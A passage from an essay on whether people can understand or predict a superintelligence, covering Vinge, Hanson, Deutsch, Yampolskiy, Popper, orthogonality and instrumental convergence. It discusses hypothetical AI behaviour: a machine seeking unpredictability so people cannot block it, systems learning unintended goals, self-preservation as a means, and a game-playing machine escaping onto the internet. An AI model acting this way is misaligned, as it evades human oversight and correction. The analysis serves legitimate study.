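In 1998, Hanson collected comments on Vinge's ideas and contributed one himself. In it, he disputed the goldfish comparison, which he thought assumed that minds form a single line and that no creature can understand a mind much further along. In his view, whether one mind can understand the general nature of another depends mostly on whether it can think abstractly at all and on how much it knows about minds. Goldfish fail to understand humans because they seem incapable of abstract thought, an ability our ancestors gained when they acquired general language.

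To support this, Hanson pointed to theories of language, logic and computation, which sharply distinguish restricted systems from general ones that can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results. Even a rather stupid program, he argued, can take in almost anything if someone explains it in enough detail. He allowed that understanding the most capable new minds might require concepts nobody has developed yet, but saw little reason to doubt that someone could explain them to us. He also argued that humanity isn't bound by the limits of what one person can handle, because groups already understand things that none of their members do.

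Vinge replied, "I certainly do not have any killer argument to counter this." He offered some points for his intuition, but admitted that several of them assumed superhuman minds would resemble distributed computer systems. He still found the mild form of his claim very credible: that progress would become less knowable. His intuition still favoured the strong form, although a view closer to Hanson's had become increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years.

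Vinge then described a superhuman creature that would fit Hanson's view. Its self-aware part might be no deeper than a human mind, but it would draw on a vast unconscious apparatus that gave it extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge found this creature fairly easy to imagine. It might still be a poor teacher. People often cannot say where a good hunch came from, and if the creature's best ideas came to it as hunches, it might not be able to explain them either.

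In a message later that month, Vinge said that earlier technological changes had stayed within the natural flexibility of the human mind. He expected the coming change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. But Hanson thought that difference was so large because general language arrived in between. The next step would put people in the chimpanzee's position only if there were a second threshold like language, and neither man had evidence about whether there is one.

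The physicist David Deutsch argues that human understanding cannot have a ceiling. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that anyone can explain. His argument rests partly on a principle from computer science, that any computer above a fairly low threshold can compute whatever any other computer can, given enough time and memory. If brains are computers above that threshold, a greater mind could surpass them only in speed and memory, and people can add both by using machines. Deutsch thinks that claiming something would still be beyond us amounts to claiming that the world cannot be explained, which he compares to an appeal to the supernatural.

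The computer science is sound, but it doesn't establish all of this. A clerk with enough paper and time could carry out by hand every instruction of a program that beats the world chess champion, and still play chess badly without it. Deutsch's conclusion requires that people be able to acquire the greater mind's understanding, not just carry out its steps. He thinks they could, since understanding is a kind of program that a brain can come to run. That may be true, but nobody has shown that a human brain can learn every such program. And if most of the thinking takes place in the added machinery, it is no longer clear that a human is the one who understands.

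### An air conditioner in the eleventh century

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, part of an online reference work on AI, gives the example of someone in the eleventh century looking at the complete blueprint of a modern air conditioner. They might not recognise the machine as a way to cool a room, because it depends on regularities in nature that nobody had worked out yet.

A patient teacher could explain an air conditioner to an eleventh-century reader. If the reader's household keeps its drinking water cool in a porous clay jar, the lesson can begin there. Water seeps through the clay and evaporates, taking heat with it. An air conditioner does much the same with a liquid sealed in a loop of pipe. The liquid absorbs heat as it evaporates in the part of the loop inside the room. A pump then squeezes the vapour, which makes it hot enough to give off that heat outdoors and turn back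 into liquid. The electric motor would take more lessons, but a waterwheel could drive the pump instead. People in the eleventh century were already intelligent enough to understand all of this.

Teaching can close the reader's gap in knowledge, but no amount of it will give Wolpert's dog the capacity to understand the blueprint. The two gaps look alike at first because the reader and the dog are both lost in front of it. A successful lesson shows that the pupil lacked only knowledge, but a failed one could mean either that the pupil lacks the capacity or that the teacher started in the wrong place.

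The example favours Hanson's side, but less than it seems to. A human designed the air conditioner, so we already knew that a human mind could understand it. The same is true of nearly every other machine that would have baffled people in the past. Cases where people have learned from an AI system's discoveries are better evidence. Some already exist, but none of those discoveries were made by a superintelligence.

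Even a pupil able to understand every step of an argument might run out of time. Suppose a machine produces a proof a billion lines long, and a mathematician checks one line every ten seconds, ten hours a day. She would need about 760 years to finish. A thousand mathematicians sharing the work could finish in about nine months. They would then have good reason to believe the theorem, but perhaps nobody would know why it was true.

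Hanson's point about groups helps with some cases of this kind. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, but the company can build it, repair it and work out why it failed. This works because people designed the airliner in sections with fairly simple connections between them. The wing designers need to know how much an engine weighs and how much thrust it produces, but can ignore most of what happens inside it. People design things this way partly because they cannot keep much in mind at once, and Wolpert puts the limit of working memory at about seven items.

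A superintelligence with a far larger working memory than ours would have less need to divide its designs into sections. It might build a machine in which every part affected every other. A thousand specialists could then each understand one part, but none could predict what the whole machine would do. We don't know how common such designs would be, or whether a superintelligence trying to make its work understandable to people could avoid them without giving up much.

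### No single ladder

Kelly (2017) argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities that vary separately, not a ladder with dogs below humans and superintelligence above, as the comparison with animals assumes. He says no scientific evidence supports ranking animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a blue whale by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do. He expects AI to bring many unfamiliar kinds of mind, each better than ours in some ways, and compares them to aeroplanes, which fly in a way no animal does.

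If Kelly is right, step two of the usual argument, that a superintelligence would be to humans as humans are to dogs, has no clear meaning. Dogs and humans aren't separated by a measurable distance, so a superintelligence can't be the same distance above us. Human understanding could still have a ceiling, because a mind that thinks in an unfamiliar way could be harder to follow than one that thinks as we do, only faster. Fodor's phrase about being smart in the wrong way fits Kelly's view well.

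Kelly's objection does not rule out superintelligence either. One athlete can beat another at every event in the decathlon without there being a single quantity called athleticism. Kelly thinks no machine will beat humans at every task, because a general-purpose mind cannot outperform specialised ones. AI development since 2017 has not fit that rule very closely, as the same general-purpose models now write software and prove theorems.

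His argument about time is stronger. He points out that the equivalence of all computers, on which Deutsch relies, holds only with unlimited time and memory, and that no real machine has either. Two systems that could eventually compute the same things may differ greatly in what they can do in a limited time. Deutsch could reply that people will keep adding speed and memory, but they would have to add them quickly enough to keep up with the machine.

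### What each side would have to show

Someone who believes human understanding has a ceiling cannot give an example of an idea above it, because an idea that a person could state in full would not be beyond human understanding. McGinn tries to get around this by naming a question and arguing that we could never find the answer. To succeed, he would need an account of how humans form concepts that is detailed enough to show which ones we could never form, even with every possible tool and teacher. It would be easier to support the weaker claim that a superintelligence would make things whose shortest adequate explanation was too long or too complicated for people to absorb in the time they had.

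Those who deny a ceiling would have to show that people can express every explanation in a form they can use, and say how long that would take. The success of science so far is weaker evidence than it seems, because a species with a ceiling would recognise as problems only the things it could think about, and so might also have a long record of success. Hanson's threshold and Deutsch's universality are reasons to expect that people could follow much of what a superintelligence did, but neither is a basis for estimating how much of it they could absorb in a lifetime.

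Even if Deutsch is right, people might be unable to predict what a superintelligence will create. He says in the same book that nobody can foresee the content of knowledge that no one has created yet. A mathematician can predict that someone will prove a certain theorem within ten years, but if she could predict every line of the proof, she would already have it. The eleventh-century reader could have learned how an air conditioner works, but he could not have predicted its invention. He might well have predicted that people with much greater skill would find better ways to keep a house cool.

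## Logic and computation: what can be proved about predicting a smarter agent

We can forecast that people will find better ways to cool a house without saying how. Forecasts about more capable minds often have to leave out the method too, partly for reasons of logic.

### Vinge's Principle

Vinge's Principle is that, in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less capable agent cannot predict exactly what a more capable one will do. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you always knew where Deep Blue would move, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Deep Blue's programmers could not play at that level, so they could not have foreseen all its moves. The same was true of the makers of later programs such as AlphaGo. John Campbell objected to Vinge's story for much the same reason.

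Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the idea into a short proof. His claim is that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. He argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
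3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. So the supposition is false, and no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The second line holds only if the predictions come in time. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A clerk who worked through its program by hand, at one position a minute without a break, could predict exactly a move that took the machine three minutes, but would need nearly 70,000 years to do it.

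The third line holds only if the predictions cover every situation the machine might meet. Someone who learned the moves of a single game in advance could replay that game, but wouldn't know what to play if an opponent made a different move.

Whether a person can predict a smarter agent also depends on what equipment they may use. If a chess program makes no random choices, an engineer can run a second copy on a faster computer and see each move before the first copy makes it. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the engineer and the second copy together play at least as well as the first copy. To predict a superintelligence this way, people would have to run another superintelligence, with whatever dangers the first one had.

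Even if these conditions are met, the argument shows only that nobody can predict every decision, and people may still be able to predict most of them. The paper's later title, given in the reference list of *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), is more exact and refers to "Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent". Yampolskiy had already accepted in 2019 that statistical forecasts could do better than chance.

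*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* instead bases the proof on the assumptions that an agent needs a good model of its surroundings to act intelligently and that smarter agents have better models. To predict a smarter agent, a less intelligent one would have to reproduce the better model using only its own worse one. The essay argues that the less intelligent agent probably couldn't make up for this by thinking faster, because the pressures that make an agent smarter also tend to make it faster.

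But one model can be better than another overall and still be worse at some predictions. A grandmaster understands far more about chess than his wife does, but she may be better than he is at predicting when he will get up for coffee during a game. So the rebuilt proof doesn't quite work. It does make it plausible that prediction gets steadily harder as the gap in intelligence widens, a possibility Yampolskiy's version doesn't address.

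### Recognising an answer, and games that anyone can master

People can often check an answer they could not have found. Few people can find the prime factors of 8,051 in their heads, but most can confirm with pencil and paper that 83 times 97 is 8,051. A club chess player might never spot a forced checkmate six moves deep, but could easily follow it when shown the moves. So people might recognise a machine's good ideas even if they could not have predicted them.

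Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, describes where this stops working. He calls an agent strongly uncontainable when it knows facts that people lack and can use them to make plans that people would not recognise as good beforehand. The eleventh-century reader of the air conditioner's blueprint was in this position. He would soon have understood what the machine was for if someone had switched it on, so a trial run is another way to check an answer. But trial runs work poorly when people get only one try, or when the harm takes years to show.

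Yudkowsky adds that a machine no cleverer than people could still surprise them by searching among options they find hard to handle. A surprising plan is therefore only weak evidence of a superior mind.

Vinge's Principle excludes domains where perfect play is possible, and noughts and crosses is the standard example. The game has so few positions that an ordinary adult can learn never to lose. A superintelligence could do no better, so every game between them would end in a draw. The adult might not predict each move, because several openings are equally safe, but would already have considered every move the superintelligence could make.

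But every game is played in the physical world, where a machine may have options outside the game. In Yudkowsky's example, a machine playing noughts and crosses turns some of its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. The forecast of a draw is safe only if the machine has no such options, and being sure of that is much harder than learning the game.

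### A chess match in numbers

Chess is complicated enough for Vinge's Principle to apply, and it has a rating system that allows an actual calculation. The Elo system gives each player a number. If one player's rating is *D* points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Regan (2024), in *Time and Difficulty*, puts world-championship play at about 2,800 and the chess program Stockfish 16 at 3,544. A person rated 2,744 would be exactly 800 points below the program and still one of the strongest players alive. Only 35 people had ratings above 2,700 in July 2026, according to ChessBase's *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*.

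With a gap of 800 points, *E* is 1/(1 + 10^(−2)), or about 0.99. Over a hundred games, the program might win 98 and draw two. The figure is rough because programs earn their ratings mostly by playing one another, but nobody doubts that the program would win the match.

Suppose a spectator can guess each of the program's moves correctly half the time, and the program makes 40 moves in a game. She gets 20 right on average, but her chance of getting all 40 right is (1/2)^40, or about one in 10^12. A spectator who is right nine times out of ten would still predict a whole game correctly only about once in 68 attempts.

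As an agent gets smarter, an observer becomes less sure of its next action and more sure of the result it will reach. Writers on AI call this Vingean uncertainty.

### RandomBlue

It seems odd that anyone could predict the end of a game much better than its moves, since the moves determine the end. In a thought experiment, you write down a probability for every legal move before each of Deep Blue's turns. Your forecasts can be well calibrated even if you aren't good at predicting its moves. If there are 20 legal moves and you give each of them 5%, the moves you call 5% likely will happen about 5% of the time. Someone then builds a second player, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using your probabilities.

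In any position, you would make exactly the same prediction about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but you would expect to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue.

RandomBlue loses because it picks its moves at random, using the probabilities in your forecast, and so it sometimes plays bad moves that you couldn't rule out. Suppose you forecast well, and at each turn give only 2% of your probability to moves that are in fact blunders. Over 40 moves, the chance that RandomBlue plays at least one blunder is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. Deep Blue would play hardly any. If Deep Blue makes a move that you thought unlikely, you should suspect that the move is better than you realised, whereas if RandomBlue makes the same move, you should suspect that it picked a bad one by chance.

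Yudkowsky had used an earlier version, with Kasparov in place of Deep Blue, in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008). One reader objected that the random player would never make a terrible move if the forecaster gave that move zero probability. This is true, but few forecasters could safely rule out every bad move, because they cannot always tell which moves are bad. Another reader thought that if Kasparov forecast his own moves, a random player using his probabilities would play extremely well. So the gap between the real player and the random one depends on how much the forecaster doesn't know.

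A perfect reasoner could not hold both expectations at once. She would multiply her probabilities through every possible game to get a chance of winning, which would have to be the same for both opponents. Nobody can do that calculation. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* explains that the rules of chess determine what follows from every move, but neither human players nor Stockfish can see all the consequences. People therefore forecast the winner from other knowledge, such as the program's record or how it compares moves. Their beliefs about an agent's individual actions don't include that knowledge.

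Without such knowledge, an observer could not predict the result at all. An opponent who moves at random also surprises you constantly, but each surprise makes you more confident that you will win, as a third reader pointed out. Yampolskiy's rule of thumb is that surprise grows with the difference in intelligence between the two agents. Nobody can use the rule in reverse to infer intelligence from surprise, because random moves are surprising too.

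### An agent that wants to be unpredictable

The philosopher Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considered an agent that, unlike Deep Blue, wants to prove a particular forecaster wrong. The agent knows what information the forecaster has and can work out what that information implies before it has to choose.

Suppose the forecaster's information implied, correctly, that the agent would take the left-hand road. The agent would work this out too, and take the right-hand one. So the information must either imply a false prediction or imply nothing about the choice. This argument holds even if the agent is no smarter than the forecaster, as long as it can repeat the forecaster's calculation. A superintelligence could presumably do that easily, if it knew what the forecaster knew.

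A forecaster can still make vaguer predictions, and Scriven notes that confidence in a prediction rises as it contains less information. If there are a hundred roads, the forecaster can be fairly confident that the agent won't take the fifty-seventh, but that prediction is of little use. A forecaster can also keep some information secret, so that the agent can't be sure of repeating the calculation.

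Scriven's definition of such an agent includes a further limit, which matters more for a superintelligence. The agent must value surprising the forecaster more than the whole difference in value between its best and worst options. If someone forecasts that a chess player will win, she can refute the forecast by losing on purpose, but she will do so only if she cares more about refuting it than about the game. If she is choosing between two equally good openings, even a slight wish to surprise is enough. A superintelligence might have a practical reason to be unpredictable, since people who foresaw its next step could block it. Its methods would then be hard to predict, but it would have no reason to give up the result it wanted just to refute a forecast.

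### What no procedure can tell about every program

Vinge's Principle compares two minds. Other limits on prediction apply to computer programs of any kind, including very stupid ones.

The oldest of these limits dates from 1936, when the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and does the opposite of the answer, running for ever if the answer is "it stops" and stopping if the answer is "it runs for ever". The procedure would therefore be wrong about this program. Scriven's agent escapes its forecaster in the same way, but the program needs no motive to do so.

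Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem covers any behaviour that some programs show and others don't, such as printing the word "yes". No procedure can examine an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether it will behave that way. If one could, it would also reveal which programs stop. You could take any program, silence its output, and add a final instruction to print "yes". The new program would print "yes" only if the original stopped.

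Even a very short program with no intelligence can be hard to predict. A few lines of code can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and stop on finding one. To predict whether this program stops, you would have to settle a question that Christian Goldbach raised in 1742 and that mathematicians failed to answer for centuries.

These theorems rule out a single method that works on every program, but they don't rule out proofs about particular programs. Writers on AI sometimes overlook this limit. Yampolskiy quotes Rahwan and Cebrian, who write that Turing and Alonzo Church showed it to be impossible to ensure that an algorithm has certain properties without running it. But a programmer can prove, without running it, that a particular sorting routine will always finish. Running a program is not always enough to establish what it will do, either, since a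 program that has run for a year without printing "yes" might still print it tomorrow.

Rice's theorem also allows engineers to build a checker that approves a program only when it can prove that the program behaves as it should, and rejects all others, including many that would have been fine. The theorem therefore leaves open whether someone could build a superintelligence with provable limits on its behaviour, though no method can determine for every possible machine whether it stays within such limits. A superintelligence would face the same restriction when examining other programs, including designs for its own successor.

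### Processes without a short cut

Some predictions are possible in principle but take as long as the process itself. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut for predicting it. To learn its state after a million steps, you have to work through all million or do something equally laborious. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives an example of a process that does have a shortcut. A coin starts heads up and turns over once a minute. You know it will show heads after a hundred minutes without imagining each turn, because an even number of turns brings it back to where it started.

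Wolfram studied this with cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns black or white to each combination, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules. Some quickly produce a blank row. Others produce patterns that look random, and one, rule 110, can carry out any computation a computer can. Wolfram suspected from his experiments that most of the complicated rules were irreducible, and that irreducible processes in nature explain why scientists find complex systems so hard to predict.

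If so, parts of the future would be unpredictable even to someone who knew all the laws involved, whether or not a superintelligence ever existed. But people seldom need every detail, as Israeli and Goldenfeld point out in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They asked whether an observer who sees only a blurred version of an automaton could predict that version directly.

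They grouped the cells into blocks and replaced each block with a single coarse cell, using a fixed scheme. They then looked for a new rule that would govern the coarse cells exactly. Running this rule on the coarsened starting row always had to give the same result as running the original rule and then coarsening the outcome.

Rule 146, whose patterns look random, shows how this can help. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and made each block a coarse cell, black only if all three cells were black. The coarse cells follow rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. Solid black regions therefore shrink from both ends at a steady rate. Someone who knows this can predict without a simulation that a solid black stretch of 63 cells will be gone within 33 steps of the original automaton, whatever the cells around it do. She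 still can't predict what pattern will replace it.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse version of this kind for 240 of the 256 rules. They don't know whether the other 16 have no coarse version or whether the search needed more computing power. A coarse version doesn't always make prediction easy, because the new rule can be as complicated as the old one.

Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that they knew to be provably irreducible, and the easy prediction they found for it is trivial. The rule never creates the pattern white, black, white, black, white, so this pattern can appear only in the starting row. To show that an irreducible process can have more interesting predictable features, they built an automaton in which each cell carries a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow rule 128, so an observer who ignores the letters can easily predict the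 digits. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argue that nearly every cellular automaton has a coarse description if the blocks are large enough.

These results show that an irreducible process can be predictable in some respects, but they don't guarantee that those are the respects people care about. A proof that a machine would never produce a certain pattern of five cells would be little help to someone who wanted to know what it would do to the climate.

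Physicists routinely make coarse predictions. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing about 10^25 air molecules. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the room's temperature stays predictable because the differences between molecules average out. Yampolskiy compares this to predicting what an intelligent system will do overall without knowing its intermediate steps.

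The comparison with a gas is misleading in one respect, because the stronger chess player steers towards a result, while a gas does not steer towards a temperature. Her result is predictable because she keeps correcting for whatever happens on the board, including her opponent's attempts to stop her. One brilliant move can decide a game, so the result is not an average of the moves. A superintelligence need not consist of many similar parts whose differences cancel, so forecasts about it would have to rely mostly on what it was steering towards.

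### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper made an earlier version of Deutsch's point that nobody can foresee the content of new knowledge. He aimed it at Marxism and other theories that claim to have found laws of history. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the argument from the 1957 preface to Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism*. It says that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the future course of history. Popper found the second premise convincing in itself, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow".

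He accepted that this was not yet a proof, but said that he had one elsewhere. It was meant to show that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results. This limit applies only to the predictor's own results, so a teacher can predict what her class will discover in tomorrow's experiment, and a superintelligence might predict human discoveries in the same way. People could not predict the superintelligence's discoveries, because anyone who could state a discovery in full would already have made it. Yampolskiy's proof has the same form, but it concerns what the machine decides rather than what it knows.

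Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* argues that Popper's second premise is true only by definition. If future knowledge means knowledge that people don't have now, then nobody has it now. This doesn't prove that there will be any such knowledge, or that a present guess about what people will later accept must fail. The article accepts that the future will probably bring discoveries nobody expects, but denies that logic can prove this.

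It also mentions, but does not pursue, the reply that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. Predicting what a device will do without knowing how it will work is easiest when people already want the result. Few people in 1890 were asking for photographs of the bones in a living hand, and Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 while studying something else. A superintelligence might make many things that no one has yet wished for, and Popper's argument is strongest for those.

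Popper applied this argument to historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge influences them, and he did not object to conditional predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he distinguished these, which have the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place", from unconditional prophecies that Y will take place. Astronomers can date eclipses years ahead because the solar system is isolated and keeps repeating itself, but human society is neither isolated nor repetitive.

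A world with a superintelligence in it would presumably repeat itself even less, so Popper's argument is a strong objection to forecasts of what would happen in that world and when. It is a much weaker objection to conditional forecasts, for example that a machine trying to run more computers would seek more electricity. The thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, consists of such conditional forecasts. They could still be wrong if the machine found a way to do without those means.

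### Knowing what the agent wants

In his essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines visiting a strange city and being driven to the airport by a local friend. He cannot predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive, even without knowing where in the city they start. His confidence depends on knowing that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the roads. Without the first, the other two don't help him predict the destination, because a driver who wants to go somewhere else will get there just as reliably.

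The chess program's expected score of 0.99 likewise depends on its trying to win. An equally strong program that was trying to lose would score close to zero. Suppose a spectator is 90% sure that the program is playing to win and thinks that otherwise it is playing to lose. She should expect it to score about 0.89. If she thinks the two equally likely, she should expect about 0.5, and neither the 800-point advantage nor a larger one would help her predict who will win.

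Deep Blue's programmers had no such uncertainty, because they had written the instructions it used to compare positions. Yampolskiy cites Vinge's Principle as implying that a machine designing a more capable successor has to approve it without knowing exactly what it will do, so the designer must judge the design in some other way. A superintelligence that wanted its successor to pursue the same aims would have to solve this problem too.

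In a comment on Vinge that Yampolskiy reprints, Bostrom suggested that people could predict a great deal from a machine's values. A superintelligence would be very good at making the world fit its values, and people could influence those values. So a fairly short list of the values its makers might hold would give a fairly short list of possible futures. This works only if the makers succeed in giving the machine the values they intend.

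*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* argues that developers may not know a system's goals, because they train present systems and cannot write a goal directly into them. A system can learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. The essay adds that developers need to know a system's goal more accurately as it becomes more capable, since a system that pursues a slightly wrong goal effectively can do more damage than one that pursues it badly.

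The essay considers three ways to learn a system's goals: training it so that its goals are predictable, examining its internal workings, and testing its behaviour in a secure setting. The last two require an existing system, and nobody has built a superintelligence, so anyone who wants to predict its results today has to begin with the goals it would probably have.

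## Reasoning from goals: what an unknown mind would probably want

In Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?*, the journalist John Horgan collects very different guesses by scientists and novelists about what a superintelligence would do. Machines in films usually want power, freedom or love. Horgan points out that these are social goals, which would mean little to a machine that had merged with all the others and already controlled everything. He asks how such a mind would spend its time.

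The physicist Freeman Dyson thought a superintelligence would seek knowledge forever. The novelist Olaf Stapledon imagined it as an artist whose works are whole universes. The physicist Frank Tipler argued in 1994 that it would bring every creature that ever lived back to life in a simulated paradise. The science writer John Horgan suggests it would puzzle over where it came from, an idea he admits was inspired by drugs.

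The predictions resemble the people who made them, since the scientist predicted a scientist and the novelist predicted an artist. Dyson did have an argument for his. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some questions undecided, so mathematicians will never run out of problems, and Dyson thought the same was probably true of physics. But this shows only that a machine would always have more mathematics to do, not that it would want to do it. There are also infinitely many whole numbers, and that doesn't give a machine a reason to count them. Tipler's prediction has the same gap, because a machine able to resurrect the dead would still need a reason to do it.

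The guess that a superintelligence would play games comes from people who study and design them. *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide* (Isaksen, Togelius and colleagues, 2016) gives several reasons for it. The makers might build in a wish to play, or the machine might start as a copy of a human brain and keep the human fondness for games. It might also play to learn. The paper cites a theory by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which any system that tries to learn as fast as possible will look for problems it has only partly mastered. Made-up problems of this kind are safer than real ones, and a made-up problem of the right difficulty is more or less a game.

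The argument from learning depends much less on the tastes of Isaksen and colleagues, because it treats play as a means to an end. A machine with almost any aim might want to learn, so it might want to practise. It is less clear that people would recognise the practice as a game or be included in it. Isaksen and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might play with humans to study them, since they would be the most advanced other minds on the planet. They infer what the games might be like from how adults play with children and how humans play with animals. The possibilities range from something like bullfighting, with people as the bulls, to enormous treasure hunts.

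### Bostrom's short list

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom proposed that, instead of guessing like this, we list the values that the most influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence is built, and work out the future that each would lead to. For each value, some state of the world contains as much of it as possible. Bostrom called these states attractors, and he expected the world to settle into one of them, since a superintelligence would not change its most basic values. He called this the track hypothesis, because once events were on a particular track, they would continue to the state at its end.

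As an example of a strange value, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose sole purpose is to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. He used it to argue against the idea that any sufficiently clever machine would rebel and take up a worthier cause. He saw nothing implausible about such a mind except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build one, so he left benches off the list. But training can produce goals that nobody chose. If that could happen to a superintelligence, the list is no longer short, because it has to include values no human holds.

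Bostrom also admitted that people might know which value the machine was trying to maximise and still be unable to work out which physical structure would maximise it. If the value were total pleasure, for instance, nobody could say what a universe with the most pleasure would look like. Even someone who could describe that universe might not know what it would feel like to live in it.

Small differences in a value can also lead to very different worlds. A machine maximising total happiness would have a reason to create as many happy minds as it could, while one maximising average happiness might keep only a few, all of them ecstatic. Even park benches are harder to predict than they seem, because a machine can make the most benches by making the smallest ones that still count, and that size depends on its definition of a bench.

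### Could a brilliant mind want park benches?

Bostrom later called the assumption behind the park benches the orthogonality thesis. It holds, with some caveats, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at finding ways to reach goals. Skill at chess, for example, doesn't determine whether a program plays to win or to lose.

The thesis is about which goals are possible, but a forecast also has to estimate which are likely. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) points out that a system trained for a particular task may be more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things a mind could want. This is compatible with the thesis, which only rules out inferring a system's goal from its intelligence alone.

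Some philosophers think we can infer something about a mind's goals from its intelligence. If moral realists are right that there are objective moral truths, a very intelligent machine might discover them much as it discovers mathematical ones. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that a machine that was a genuine moral agent would then come to share these objective values, whether or not its designers wanted it to. It also describes a second route, in which the values that evolved in humans become part of the machine's own view of the world.

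The weak point is the step from knowing what is right to wanting to do it. People often know that they shouldn't do something and do it anyway. *Against Coercion* notes that agents can break moral laws, though they can't break physical ones. To get from moral knowledge to good behaviour, the paper has to assume that moral truths would motivate the machine, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about.

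Even if the moral realists are right, their view might not help much with forecasting, because people could predict the machine's aims only as well as they knew the moral truth. For example, a slave-owner in 1700 who was told that a machine would always do what was right might have expected it to return runaway slaves to their owners.

Another objection is that intelligence and values are not separate in real minds. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that classical decision theory merely assumes they are, by using one set of variables for what an agent knows and an independent set for what it wants. The paper calls scenarios in which a superintelligence turns the Earth into paperclips "highly unrealistic" for this reason. This is a fair complaint about anyone who treats a convenient mathematical assumption as a fact about minds. But evidence about how evolved minds acquire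 their values can show only which combinations of intelligence and values are common, not that a mind devoted to paperclips is impossible, particularly if that mind did not evolve.

*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) used a language model to classify why fictional machines made bad decisions in 13,058 moments from 783 works of science fiction. The most common reason was that they misinterpreted their instructions (14.8%), while strategic advantage accounted for only 0.3%. When the researchers tested a real model on the paperclip scenario, its answers showed a good grasp of ethics and of what people intend, and they concluded that their data appeared to challenge the orthogonality thesis. But the thesis allows for a machine that understands perfectly well what people want and doesn't care. The results are better evidence about what training on human writing tends to produce, which may matter more for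 predicting real machines than what is possible in principle.

### Three goals that need a power station

People may be able to predict what a machine will need even if they can't tell what its final goals are. This is the idea behind instrumental convergence, which Steve Omohundro argued for in 2008 and Bostrom later developed. Bostrom lists five likely means: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the first with a robot that has to fetch the coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off.

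Consider three machines with almost nothing in common:

- **One wants to calculate as many digits of π as possible.** Every digit takes computation, and computation takes electricity.
- **One wants to draw a company's logo across the face of the Moon.** It needs energy to launch its equipment and move the dust around, and computing power to design the equipment and steer it.
- **One wants a particular forest to stay exactly as it is.** It needs computing power to forecast fires, droughts and beetles, and energy to pump water and run the machines that deal with them.

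All three might begin by building a power station and a data centre. An observer could predict those buildings without knowing any of the machines' goals, but couldn't use them to tell the machines apart.

The predictions get less reliable later on. The machine that calculates π can always use more electricity. The one that draws a logo on the Moon may need very little once it finishes, unless it has to protect the logo from meteorites. The one that protects the forest would presumably build its power station elsewhere, and might decide that a modest one was enough. So the thesis is better at predicting what sort of thing a machine will build than how much of it, though the amount matters a great deal to people living nearby.

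The same reasoning also works in reverse, from a machine to its maker's goals. Suppose explorers find an alien machine and don't know what it is for. If it contains hard metal pipes, they can guess that something flows through them and that the builders wanted the pipes to keep their shape. If it contains superconducting cables, which carry electricity without losing any to resistance, they can guess that the builders wanted to move electrical power efficiently. They might correctly conclude that an intelligent being designed the machine for some purpose without ever finding out what that purpose was.

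This depends on the explorers knowing the relevant physics. Nobody had observed superconductivity before 1911, so explorers in 1900 wouldn't have known why the cables were so cold. If a superintelligence used principles that humans haven't discovered, we might not see the point of some of its equipment either.

### Having money and trying to get it

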